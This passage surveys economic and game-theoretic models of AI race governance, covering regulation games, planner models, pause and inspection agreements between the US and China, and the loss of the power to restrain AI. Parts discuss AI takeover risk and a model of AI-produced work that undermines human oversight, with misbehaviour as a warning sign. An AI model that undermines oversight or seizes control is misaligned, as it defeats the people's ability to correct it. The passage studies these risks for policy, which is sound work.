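If safety work takes 1.5 years and e is 0.5, the work is finished before the half-year rival reaches danger. The failure rate then stays at 26 percent, provided the rival adopts the results. The simulation leaves out any effect of the halt on the rival, which might slow down because it has nobody to copy, or speed up because researchers move there.

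If the rival's government applied the same measure at the same time, the leader would again reach danger first. With three years of safety work, the failure rates would return to 35 percent at e = 0 and 82 percent at e = 0.5. Two governments acting together therefore have the same chance as one government that could reach every developer, but both still have to act early and remove most of the speed if feedback is strong.

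## Models of a government that regulates developers

A government can slow every developer by a fixed share, as in the simulation above. It can also write rules that change developers' incentives, or decide in advance how fast AI may progress. Modellers have studied the rules mainly with evolutionary games, and the pace mainly with models of a single planner.

### A race in which developers copy success

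In evolutionary game theory, each player follows a fixed strategy instead of calculating the best choice, and higher-earning strategies spread because other players copy them. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to an AI race.

In the main simulations, 100 developers race one another in pairs. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer skips them and moves at a higher speed s, but with probability p a disaster wipes out everything it has earned. The first to finish wins a prize, and two equally fast developers share it. Developers then compare results and tend to copy whoever earned more, though they occasionally change strategy at random.

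If the race is short, the prize outweighs all other earnings, so payoffs can be measured as a share of the prize per unit of time. Two safe developers get 1/2 each. An unsafe developer always beats a safe one and finishes s times as fast, so its expected payoff is (1 − p)s and the safe developer gets nothing. Two unsafe developers have an expected payoff of (1 − p)s/2 each.

These payoffs produce two boundaries for p. Developers earn more when both are safe than when both are reckless if 1/2 > (1 − p)s/2, which simplifies to p > 1 − 1/s. Copying favours safety only if safe developers earn more than reckless ones in a population split evenly between the two strategies. That requires 1/2 + 0 > (1 − p)s + (1 − p)s/2, which simplifies to p > 1 − 1/(3s). At s = 1.5, the boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78.

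| Chance of disaster p (s = 1.5) | Better for the developers jointly | What copying produces |
|---|---|---|
| **Above 0.78** | Safety | Safety |
| **0.33 to 0.78** | Safety | Recklessness |
| **Below 0.33** | Recklessness | Recklessness |

At p = 0.6, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Against a safe rival, a developer expects a payoff of 0.6 if it is unsafe and 0.5 if it is safe. Against an unsafe rival, it expects 0.3 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Above p = 0.67 the game becomes a Stag Hunt, but developers that copy each other still end up unsafe until p reaches 0.78.

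Regulation helps only when p is between 0.33 and 0.78. Developers become safe without it when p is higher, and it makes them worse off when p is lower. At p = 0.2, for example, two unsafe developers each have an expected payoff of 0.6, and a government that forced them to be safe would reduce this to 0.5.

The type of penalty matters too. Han and colleagues include an inspector who sometimes catches an unsafe developer and takes away its earnings for that round. Neither boundary depends on how often this happens, because one round's earnings are tiny compared with the prize. RSI would make the race short, and in a short race a penalty would change behaviour only if it threatened the prize itself. In a long race, ordinary earnings matter more than the prize. At p = 0.6, unsafe developers dominate short races and safe ones dominate long races.

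### Whose losses count

In the basic version of the model, a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. Han and colleagues found the same boundaries when the racers share the damage. Neither version includes harm to anyone outside the race, so the model does not show that a 30 percent chance of disaster is acceptable to the public.

Suppose, in a variation not in the paper, that people outside the race also lose H units for every unit of payoff a disaster destroys. The lower boundary becomes (1 − 1/s)/(1 + H), while the upper one does not change because developers do not bear the extra harm. With s = 1.5 and H = 9, regulation helps whenever p is between 3 and 78 percent, so the low-risk range in which safety rules do damage almost disappears.

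A faster race makes this correction more important. If RSI raised s to 3, the original boundaries would rise to 67 and 89 percent, so joint recklessness would be the better outcome in the model even with a 60 percent chance of disaster. With H = 9, the lower boundary would be about 7 percent.

### Punishments and pledges

A blanket punishment can work in the middle range but still do harm below it. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) let safe developers slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it, though this also slows the safe developers. If both slow down enough to stop the race, an unsafe developer no longer gains from meeting a safe one, and safe development spreads throughout the middle range.

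But the same punishment can deter risk-taking where p is low and speed is worth more than caution. A government that knew p and s could avoid this by punishing only in the middle range, but governments usually do not know these values early in a technology's life. Rewards are less likely to cause this problem. When safe developers help one another move faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff, the help can make safety more common without deterring useful risks.

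*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes punishing developers only for breaking a safety pledge. Before a race, each of two developers can pledge to be safe, and the pledge binds only if both make it. If one then breaks it, the other developer or an institution penalizes it. A developer that refuses to pledge can take risks without penalty, but the other will then usually do the same.

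The payoffs above show why this can work. A developer that refuses to pledge expects the payoff from joint recklessness, and one that keeps a pledge expects the payoff from joint safety. These are 0.3 and 0.5 at p = 0.6, so developers pledge, but 0.6 and 0.5 at p = 0.2, so they refuse. Developers make the right choice without the government having to know p, provided they know it themselves and the penalty for cheating is large enough. The mechanism fails when recklessness harms outsiders, because developers compare only their own payoffs. With H = 9 and p = 0.2, both would refuse a pledge that the public needs.

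### Paying inspectors and informing users

Enforcement depends on inspectors who can recognise unsafe work. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which the government sets targets and AI companies must hire private regulators to check their compliance. A regulator can invest in good detection or make a token effort, and companies see this choice before deciding how safe to be.

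Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can penalise those that deter unsafe behaviour best. Suppose good detection costs 1 and deters every company. The good regulator then has nobody to catch and loses 1, while a token regulator that spends nothing on detection breaks even. Bova and colleagues instead recommend "vigilant incentives", which pay every regulator unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 2, the good regulator earns 1, and a token regulator caught missing unsafe behaviour earns nothing.

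In their model, such a market balances safety against over-regulation better than direct government regulation does. It still slows companies needlessly when risks are low and speed is valuable. The government also still has to build expertise, because somebody has to notice what the private regulators missed.

In *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues add users and commentators to a game between developers and regulators, and also have language models play the four roles. A developer's payoff rises by 4 if users adopt its product and falls by 0.5 if it makes the product safe. If commentators report accurately on developers, users reject unsafe products, so a safe developer gets 3.5 and an unsafe one gets nothing. Accurate reporting can then replace formal regulation.

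If commentators report on regulators instead, users adopt AI only where regulation is effective. This supports effective regulation in most cases, but not if it costs the regulator 5 and adoption brings the regulator only 4. Commentators also investigate only if the expected gain in reputation exceeds the cost. If a commentator who doesn't investigate is wrong half the time, gains 1 in reputation when right and loses 1 when wrong, investigating is worth 1. Commentators then investigate at a cost of 0.5 but not at a cost of 5. Without a sufficient reward, accurate reporting collapses and unsafe development increases.

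Under RSI, users would have less power than in this model, because they can refuse a dangerous product but not a system that a company uses only for its own research.

### A planner who waits and learns

The other group of models replaces the rules and the race with a planner, a hypothetical government that controls the pace of AI and weighs its benefits and harms for everyone. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), the planner decides when each sector of the economy should adopt a new technology that grows faster than the old one but might cause a disaster. The planner seeks to maximise expected output minus damage, discounting future years. After a disaster, some sectors cannot switch back to the old technology.

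When the two technologies suit every sector equally well, a sector should adopt the new one if

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

N and O are the sector's yearly outputs with the new and old technologies, and they grow at rates g_N and g_O. The left side is the immediate gain. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster lies ahead, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector would be stuck with the new technology. The bracket is the loss if the sector is stuck, where d is the yearly damage as a multiple of output and ρ is the discount rate.

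Waiting helps because each quiet year is good news. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, μ starts at 20 percent. It falls to 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and to 3 percent after 40. Their formula gives these shares of sectors that should be using the new technology, if the old one grows at 2 percent a year and damage ranges from one to five times output:

| Years without a disaster | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
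|---|---|---|
| **20** | 3% | 5% |
| **30** | 29% | 14% |
| **40** | 78% | 30% |
| **50** | 100% | 58% |

Full adoption takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. Faster growth favours slower adoption because the damage grows along with the technology, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. If damage is small compared with output, faster growth favours faster adoption instead.

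Private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage from a disaster. A tax equal to the expected damage they ignore would correct this. If a disaster would cost society four times a sector's output but cost the firm only two times that output, the tax starts at 71 percent of output in the slower-growth case and falls to 12 percent after 40 years without a disaster. A government that cannot set a separate tax for each sector can instead ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a disaster looks unlikely.

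The case for waiting depends on years without a disaster being evidence that the technology is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster, if one is coming, arrives at the same rate however widely the technology has spread. With RSI, the danger might come only from systems more capable than any yet built, in which case a decade without a disaster from weaker systems would be little evidence of safety.

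### How much risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a starker choice. AI raises consumption by g a year but carries a yearly risk δ of human extinction. The planner chooses how many years, T, to run it, so as to maximise the chance of survival, e^(−δT), times the wellbeing of the survivors. It should continue as long as

g > δ × v

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6.

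Jones sets g at 10 percent and δ at 1 percent, and admits that the risk figure is made up. The planner then runs AI until v reaches 10. How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, the planner continues for 40 years, makes people 55 times as rich, and accepts a 33 percent chance of extinction. If wellbeing quickly approaches an upper limit, as in another standard formula, the planner stops after 4.5 years with a 4 percent chance of extinction. If δ is 2 percent, the planner never starts running AI under either formula, because δv starts at 0.02 × 6 = 0.12, which is more than g.

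The second formula justifies little risk in a version of the model where the danger is single and immediate. The planner accepts up to a 4.9 percent chance of extinction for 10 percent growth and up to 7.1 percent for infinite consumption. If AI also halved the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the planner would accept about 30 percent for either gain. Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse would accept less risk.

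Jones later asked how much to spend on reducing the danger. The standard figure he uses for the value of a life, about $10 million, gives a rough answer. Removing a one percentage point risk of death is worth 1 percent of that, or $100,000 per person, which is two and a half years of consumption. Spending 1 percent of a year's consumption, or $400 per person, is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.004 percentage points, but it is hard to know whether it would.

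### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who does not know how productive safety research will be. The regulator wants to guarantee that the monthly hazard rate never exceeds a ceiling and that each level of capability arrives by a deadline, which represents the lead over a rival. The goal is to find rules that meet both limits even if safety research is as unproductive as the regulator thinks possible.

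Safety knowledge takes time to build, and the ceiling determines how much is needed. Development must therefore last at least

T = ln(h/c)/(a × k)

months. Here h is the hazard of the final AI model without any safety knowledge, c is the ceiling, k is the fastest possible monthly rate of learning at the expected productivity, and a is actual productivity as a share of what was expected.

Gan uses the same 18-month race and 75 percent chance of catastrophe as in his model of competing labs. The final model's hazard, h, is about 57 times the ceiling, c, of 0.049 a month, so ln(h/c) is 4.05. With k = 0.236 and a = 1, development must take at least 17.2 months. If the deadline allows a year's delay, 30 months are available. A rule can then guarantee both the ceiling and the deadline only if a is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57.

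A workable plan needs slightly more. In Gan's plan, the lab spends a year putting all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original path a year late. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so it can then match its old pace of development with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and put most of the rest into safety. The plan fulfills both promises if a is at least 0.69. At that productivity, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services and get no service for the first 30 months. If the regulator can rule out any productivity below the expected level, a milder plan reduces that loss to 4.1 percent.

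A regulator that insists only on the ceiling faces a different uncertainty, which is how long development will be delayed. In one version of the rule, the delay is 12 months if productivity is as expected, 25 months if it is half that, and 52 months if it is a quarter.

If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because each dangerous model stays in use for longer. Measuring whether safety research works is therefore as important for a regulator as deciding how much to slow capability research.

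### Incumbents and the cost of intervention

A common objection to regulation is that it protects the companies already in the market. In their paper on voluntary commitments, Han and colleagues cite the concern that heavy rules are harder on start-ups and leave a few big firms in control. Any fixed cost is a greater burden on a smaller company. A $10 million safety audit would take 0.1% of annual revenue at a company that brings in $10 billion, but all of it at one that brings in $10 million.

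Different rules burden different firms, which is a reason to choose them carefully. A fixed cost weighs more heavily on small firms, but Acemoglu and Lensman's tax does not, because it rises with use of the technology. Gan's ceiling holds back the labs at the frontier and gives followers time to catch up, which is why Gan's model needs a deadline.

If regulation drove out small developers, the effect on safety would be unclear. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that doom is less likely when the same resources are divided among fewer firms, while Polborn found that the danger is greatest with two competitors. Large AI companies' requests for regulation don't resolve the question, because a company might make such a request either to escape a race or to shut out rivals.

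Another objection is that intervention does more harm than good. Gans (2024) cites evidence that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent because of uncertainty over whether product liability would be extended. But patent counts do not measure how much harm the threat of liability prevented.

For catastrophic risks, combining Gan's cost with Jones's value of life gives a rough comparison of the two sides. Suppose AI services were worth as much as everything Americans consume today. Losing 13 percent of them for five years would cost $26,000 per person. At $10 million per life, this is worth paying if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.26 percentage points. Gan's plan lowers the chance of catastrophe by far more, though the catastrophe he models is a loss of control, which would not necessarily kill everyone.

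Lost medical progress is a stronger objection to delay. In Jones's model, accounting for longer lives raises the acceptable risk roughly sixfold at 10 percent growth. If a delay of several years meant that some people died before life-extending treatments arrived, the losses would include lives as well as money. Whether the delay was worthwhile would then depend on how much of the risk it removed.

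### Acceleration and late action

Of these models, only Gan's has AI that speeds up its own progress. With the same computing power, research is ten times as fast at the end of the 18 months as at the start. In Han and colleagues' race, the speed advantage never changes, and AI capability doesn't accelerate in the models of private regulators and the media either. Acemoglu and Lensman assume steady growth below the discount rate of 4 percent a year, so their model cannot describe an intelligence explosion. Jones allows infinite consumption, but it arrives all at once and leaves no time to respond.

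None of the models includes a government that is slow to respond. Bova and colleagues' regulators move before the companies do, and the planners are in control from the start. Gan's regulator also commits to a rule at the start, but Gan compares pauses that begin at different times, which gives some idea of what is lost by acting late.

In his main scenario, a year's pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. Later pauses help less. After about month 17, a pause raises the risk, because the existing model is already dangerous and little development remains for new safety knowledge to protect. Without intervention, the hazard passes the ceiling in month 13. A government that took 14 months to act could still reduce the danger, but it would already have broken its promise to keep the hazard below the ceiling.

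## Simulations of delayed and incomplete restraint

Gan's comparison of early and late pauses assumes one regulator with authority over every relevant developer. Other work drops this assumption and considers cases in which a rival keeps racing, an agreement expires, or governments lose the power to act. Some of this work relies on three numbers that a group of forecasters offered only as an example.

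### A worked example and a plan

Gan's other models share two of the numbers as inputs: an 18-month takeoff, from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top human experts, and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. Both come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of August 2026 proposals for American regulation, where the catastrophe is an irreversible AI takeover. The third number is an estimate that a government cap on each company's risk would lower the chance of takeover to around 40 percent, with the United States still ahead of China. All three figures are judgements, and the forecasters describe themselves as highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe.

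They translate the 40 percent into a cap of roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies, which gives a 42 percent chance of takeover over 18 months. But a cap that slows development also lengthens the period of danger. If the takeoff lasted 30 months, the same cap would allow a 59 percent chance, and the government would have to lower it to about 0.6 percent a month to keep the total at 40 percent.

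In these proposals, the government can pause frontier development, cap risk directly, or fix how companies divide their computing power, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research. It can also bar companies from using recent models, perhaps those less than nine months old, for AI research. The forecasters think the United States could begin today with little preparation, and they want aggressive pacing by the time AI fully automates coding, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. The government would adjust its rules as it measures capabilities and watches China. The 40 percent figure does not come from a simulation of these adjustments, so it does not measure the harm from making them slowly.

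The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario the group calls "Plan A", recommends rather than predicts a longer restraint shared by the United States and China. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The aim, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), is to spread over perhaps a decade what would otherwise happen in one year. The governments agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development in 2035 at about the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centres.

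In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the US government acts because it realises, as an intelligence explosion approaches, that it cannot control events while the race continues. The scenario assumes that governments learn from warnings, so it shows what a timely response could look like but not how likely one is.

### From judgements to parameters

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a pause like Plan A's could last if either country might cheat. The model's main inputs come from the worked example.

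Gan sets the starting speed so that AI takes 18 months to move through his full capability scale. He assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the pace of research. Better AI also speeds up research, so the first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

The 75 percent figure sets the level of danger at an accumulated hazard of 1.39. Gan assumes that three quarters of this hazard falls in the last three months.

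Gan uses the forecasters' 40 percent, a guess about regulation, to set how productive safety research is. The calculation treats the figure as the result of a one-year pause at the start, during which safety research continues and computing power stays constant. For the chance of catastrophe to be 40 percent, the accumulated hazard must fall to 0.51. The pause itself adds about 0.02, so a year of safety research must cut the later hazard from 1.39 to 0.49, or by 64 percent. If the forecasters had guessed 60 percent, the same calculation would give a cut of only 36 percent.

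Two further judgements describe the rival. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but thinks China would need approximately a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan uses a follower lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12. The two can differ because the follower advances partly by diffusion, meaning that it picks up the leader's discoveries. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it fades as the gap narrows and leaves the follower with its own slower research. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

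T = ln(1 + u)/δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. A catch-up time of twice the lag implies that u is about 3.9, so diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress. With the same 12 months and a lag of four months, it would supply 94 percent, and with a lag of eight months, 58 percent. Nobody has measured this share directly. It follows from the two estimates.

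### Holding back while a rival races

When both countries race, Gan's simulation gives an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The table shows what happens if only the leader holds back. In the middle column, the danger ends for everyone when the first country finishes its takeoff, for example because its AI can protect against the other's. In the right-hand column, each country stays dangerous until it finishes its own takeoff.

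| Leader's policy | Danger ends with the first to finish | Each country stays dangerous until it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Full speed** | 80% | 99% |
| **One-year pause with safety research** | 29% | 94% |
| **5% of computing power for capability research, 25% for safety** | 41% | 86% |
| **Monthly cap on risk** | 97% | 99% |
| **Only older models for AI research** | 87% | 97% |

A one-year pause removes most of the danger in the middle column and almost none in the right-hand one. The success of a joint pause depends on the same assumption. If both countries stop for two years, the chance of catastrophe is 7 percent in the middle-column case and 79 percent in the right-hand one. Gan calls the middle-column case a substantive assumption, and nothing in the model supports it.

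The cap on risk does worst, although it would lower the danger from 75 to 65 percent if the leader had no competitor. It slows the leader late in the takeoff, when AI is most capable, which gives the follower time to catch up. Two highly capable and dangerous projects then run at the same time.

The AI Futures Project prefers a cap to fixed shares of computing power because fixed shares gain most of their extra time early. The forecasters want that time late, when the risk is higher and AI can help with safety research. They concede that early time may be better if rivals can easily steal or copy the leader's models. Nearly the same difference in timing counts against a cap in Gan's simulation, where the follower gets most of its progress from the leader and races whatever the leader does. A government choosing between the two rules therefore needs to judge whether its rival would also slow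 down.

In these runs, the leader's government commits to a policy at the start and keeps to it regardless of warnings. The follower does not react to what that government does.

### Why an agreement runs out of time

If both countries pause, neither loses ground, but either could advance in secret. Gan models this as a game that the two governments play at a review date during the pause. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth 4, which the countries share equally unless only one advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

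Mutual restraint is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1. If one country makes a successful secret advance, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without inspections, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Inspections can deter cheating because the other country restarts if it learns of the cheating in time, and both then get a payoff of 1. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent. At the start of the pause, the leader has 12 months before a cheating follower overtakes it, so inspectors need to make 0.032 findings a month, an average of one every 31 months. More frequent findings cost more, and with Gan's figure for that cost, each country would accept at most 0.056 a month, the rate at which inspections use up the whole gain from cooperating.

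The visible gap between the countries stays the same during the pause, but their computing power keeps growing. A secret programme that starts later therefore takes less time to catch up, so inspectors have to work faster.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings a month needed | Payoff after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
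| **6** | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| **12** | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| **18** | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| **24** | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which makes cooperation worth less to each country than the payoff of 1 it would get from racing. Inspections could still deter cheating after this point, but neither country would agree to pay for them.

The 18.9-month deadline comes from payoffs that Gan chose, and he says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. It also depends on how the game defines losing. In Gan's game, a country loses its position as soon as its rival overtakes the frozen frontier. If losing instead meant finishing the takeoff second, there would be no deadline. The leader could wait out a full three-year pause while the follower cheated from the first day and still finish first, because the follower's own research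 is so slow. The deadline matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example for military use.

Deterrence here also falls well short of prevention, since a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68 percent of the time. To cut that to 10 percent, inspectors would need 0.19 findings a month even at the start, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

The risks in the game are also much lower than those in the worked example behind the model. If a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, as in Gan's simulation, restarting is worth −0.2 to the leader and waiting is worth at least 0. The leader would rather let the follower cheat, so its threat to restart is not credible and more inspection does not help. After about six months of safety research, the risk of a race falls enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement can hold from month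 6.1 to month 10.4. If a full-speed takeoff carries only a 25 percent risk, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts a few days.

Governments in this game can pause, pay for inspections, cheat and restart. They learn only whether the other side has cheated. Their estimates of the danger stay fixed, so a frightening accident during the pause would not affect their decisions.

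### What verification buys

Cheaper or faster verification lengthens an agreement, and a stronger follower shortens it. Each row below changes one input in Gan's main example.

| Change | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| **None** | 18.9 |
| **Inspections cost half as much** | 31.8 |
| **Inspections cost twice as much** | Never starts |
| **Restarting takes two months** | 10.9 |
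| **Follower matches the leader's safety research, with checks** | 25.5 |
| **Computing power doubles every three months** | 10.9 |
| **Follower has as much computing power as the leader** | Never starts |
| **Leader would win 60% of control in a race** | 2.9 |

With cheaper inspections, the limit is 31.8 months only because the planned three-year pause is about to end by then anyway. Doubling the length of the takeoff moves the date only from 18.9 to 19.1 months.

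The row on matched safety research shows how negotiators can gain time without better inspections. If both countries do the same safety research, the pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable, so each will give up more to keep it going and has less to gain by cheating.

A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, because its own research does not slow as the gap closes. An agreement between such rivals cannot begin at the original cost of inspections, but it can at half that cost. Export controls that slow the follower's research, or better security that slows diffusion, would also leave more time to respond. Halving the rate of diffusion adds about three months to the catch-up time.

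Plan A's pause lasts five years, more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example. The comparison is loose, because Gan's countries stop when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, while Plan A's stop near the end of Gan's takeoff. But growing computing power is a problem for both. At Gan's growth rate, computing power would increase about a thousandfold in five years, enough for research to run about 32 times as fast once the pause ended.

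Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if such a deal broke down, the race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than one without a deal. How much this counts against a pause depends on the alternative. If an intelligence explosion is 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster one can hardly be worse. If the risk of extinction was 10 percent and a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, the stored chips could cause the explosion that the pause was meant to avoid. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this problem and proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" as a remedy.

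### When no agreement exists

In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, Amadori, Alfour and colleagues (2025) assume that countries do not coordinate to prevent dangerous AI development, and reason through what superpowers and weaker states would do. Their model is a verbal argument, without equations or a simulation.

Superpowers race towards superintelligence with heavy state support. Once AI does most of the work of improving AI, the leader's advantage can only grow. The race ends in one of three ways: the winner gains decisive power over everyone else, humanity loses control of AI, or a state that is falling behind starts a war to stop the leader.

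War becomes likely if the leader's progress is easy to see or predict, because the laggard then realises that it must act now or lose for good. Inspections that would sustain an agreement in Gan's game could therefore provoke an attack in this model. The laggard's reasoning is consistent with RAND's Monte Carlo model, in which a follower that intervened late usually failed.

Superpowers in this account can race or attack. They learn how far ahead their rival is, but never stop in response to evidence that AI itself is dangerous. Middle powers can do little except ally with a superpower and hope that it wins, keeps control of its AI and avoids a major war. Even if it does all three, they would have no protection against it. The outcomes are grim largely because the argument rules out coordination from the start, so it works better as a description of what an agreement would have to prevent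 than as a forecast.

### Losing the ability to restrain AI

All the governments discussed so far could still stop AI development, at least at home. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how they might lose that option. He starts from a regime in which states ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would undermine the limit, and verify one another's compliance. He then lists 15 developments that could make such a regime unworkable and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

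| Type of failure | Examples | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments lose track of hardware** | Chips spread too widely; production spreads to more places | Mostly difficult |
| **Limits on training stop working** | Dangerous models need less computing power; research restrictions fail | Difficult or almost impossible |
| **Dangerous models already exist** | Developers train or release them | Almost impossible |
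| **Politics prevents action** | Society depends on AI; states refuse inspections | Reversible or difficult |

The limits on training weaken as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 1,000 in about four years at the slowest of these rates, and in little more than one year at the fastest. A government would have to keep lowering its limit and monitoring ever smaller groups of chips.

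A dangerous model is harder to undo once it exists. Training one may take tens of thousands of chips, but running it takes only a few, and no state can yet prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to build a directly harmful successor, so RSI could close the window before any AI could cause a catastrophe by itself. This is a problem for the agreements above, because Gan's countries pause only once AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and the countries in Plan A pause even later. By Barnett's standard, inspectors would by then have to monitor what models are used for as well as what developers train.

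In most of the models so far, a late measure is less useful than an early one but still has some effect. The paper contains no simulation, but Barnett's list suggests adding a second hazard rate to such models, for the permanent loss of the power to act. Nobody has estimated this rate. If it were 20 percent a year, a figure invented for illustration, a government with a response lag of one year would have an 82 percent chance of still being able to act, and one with a lag of four years would have a 45 percent chance. Greater enforcement strength would not help a government that had already lost that power.

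Barnett finds no clear points of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or what a model will be able to do before developers train it. A government that waits for an unmistakable warning may get it too late, so he recommends that governments start now to track chips, keep chip production concentrated, talk to rivals and develop ways to monitor chips. These steps would not stop AI development, but they would preserve the option to stop it later, at a relatively small cost that Barnett does not quantify. The case for them is strongest for developments he rates as almost impossible to reverse. Waiting is less risky for the four of his 15 developments that he rates as reversible, which include states' refusal of inspections.

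### Whether the warning signs can be trusted

Most of these proposals need a government to notice when AI is becoming hard to control. A 2026 model from the research group EleutherAI examines how good the warning signs might be. It divides the AI work used to build new AI into two pools. Cooperative work helps people oversee and correct the next generation of systems, and uncooperative work makes this harder. Each pool tends to reproduce itself. Cooperative work also produces some uncooperative work by accident, and developers find and fix part of it.

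Uncooperative work starts at 5 percent of the total. With EleutherAI's central inputs, it settles at about 25 percent, against a danger line of 10 percent that its researchers admit is somewhat arbitrary. Any one of these changes would keep it below the line:

- Cooperative work produces about half as much uncooperative work by accident.
- Uncooperative work reproduces itself about 30 percent less effectively than cooperative work.
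- Developers put about three times as much effort into monitoring.
- They fix known problems about six times as fast.

Small changes in the other direction lead to a complete takeover by the uncooperative pool. The inputs are too uncertain to say which outcome is more likely. The result depends especially on EleutherAI's assumption that all observed misbehaviour is the kind that passes itself on to later systems, which is not true today. If only a tenth of it were, the uncooperative share would end at around 1.5 percent.

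If uncooperative work begins at a lower share and nothing else changes, it still rises to the same level in the end. So in EleutherAI's model, where AI development keeps creating new problems as it grows, a pause would need to bring lasting improvements in monitoring, repair or training to change the outcome. In Gan's model, a year of restraint has a permanent effect because the safety knowledge gained during the pause protects every later system.

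No government acts in this model, and safety policy never changes in response to what developers observe, but its runs show what a government could learn by watching. EleutherAI drew the uncertain inputs at random, and 35 percent of the runs ended well. It then checked whether observed misbehaviour was above today's level at two later points.

| When the check takes place | Runs that end well if misbehaviour is at or below today's level | Runs that end well if it is above |
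|---|---|---|
| **AI contributes as much as people to AI development** | 60% | 29% |
| **AI contributes five times as much** | 79% | 22% |

Observed misbehaviour is a useful signal, but a low reading cannot prove that AI development is safe. Every run that ended well could be matched with one that ended badly, where observed misbehaviour in the two never differed by more than two percentage points.

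Waiting for the second check gives a government better information but less time to act. In the fastest quarter of the runs that ended with more than 20 percent uncooperative work, the share passed 20 percent within about five months of AI matching the human contribution, when AI was contributing only twice as much as people. In those runs, a government that waited for the second check would be too late, and one with a response lag of a year would be too late even if it acted on the first.

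## Exercises with human players and with language models

People in a role-playing exercise can attempt any move, not only those a modeller wrote down, and a facilitator decides whether it works. Exercises can therefore bring out moves that the models above omit, but their results also depend on the facilitator's judgement.

### Intelligence Rising

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most groups had 8 to 12 players, though conference games had 20 to 60. The players came from university courses, think tanks, student groups, training programmes and, in four games, AI companies. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do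 so.

The four teams are usually the US government, the Chinese government and a technology company from each country. A turn covers two years. In each turn, a team takes up to two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, and divides its research effort among AI projects. All teams commit before seeing what the others have chosen, and they can keep their choices secret.

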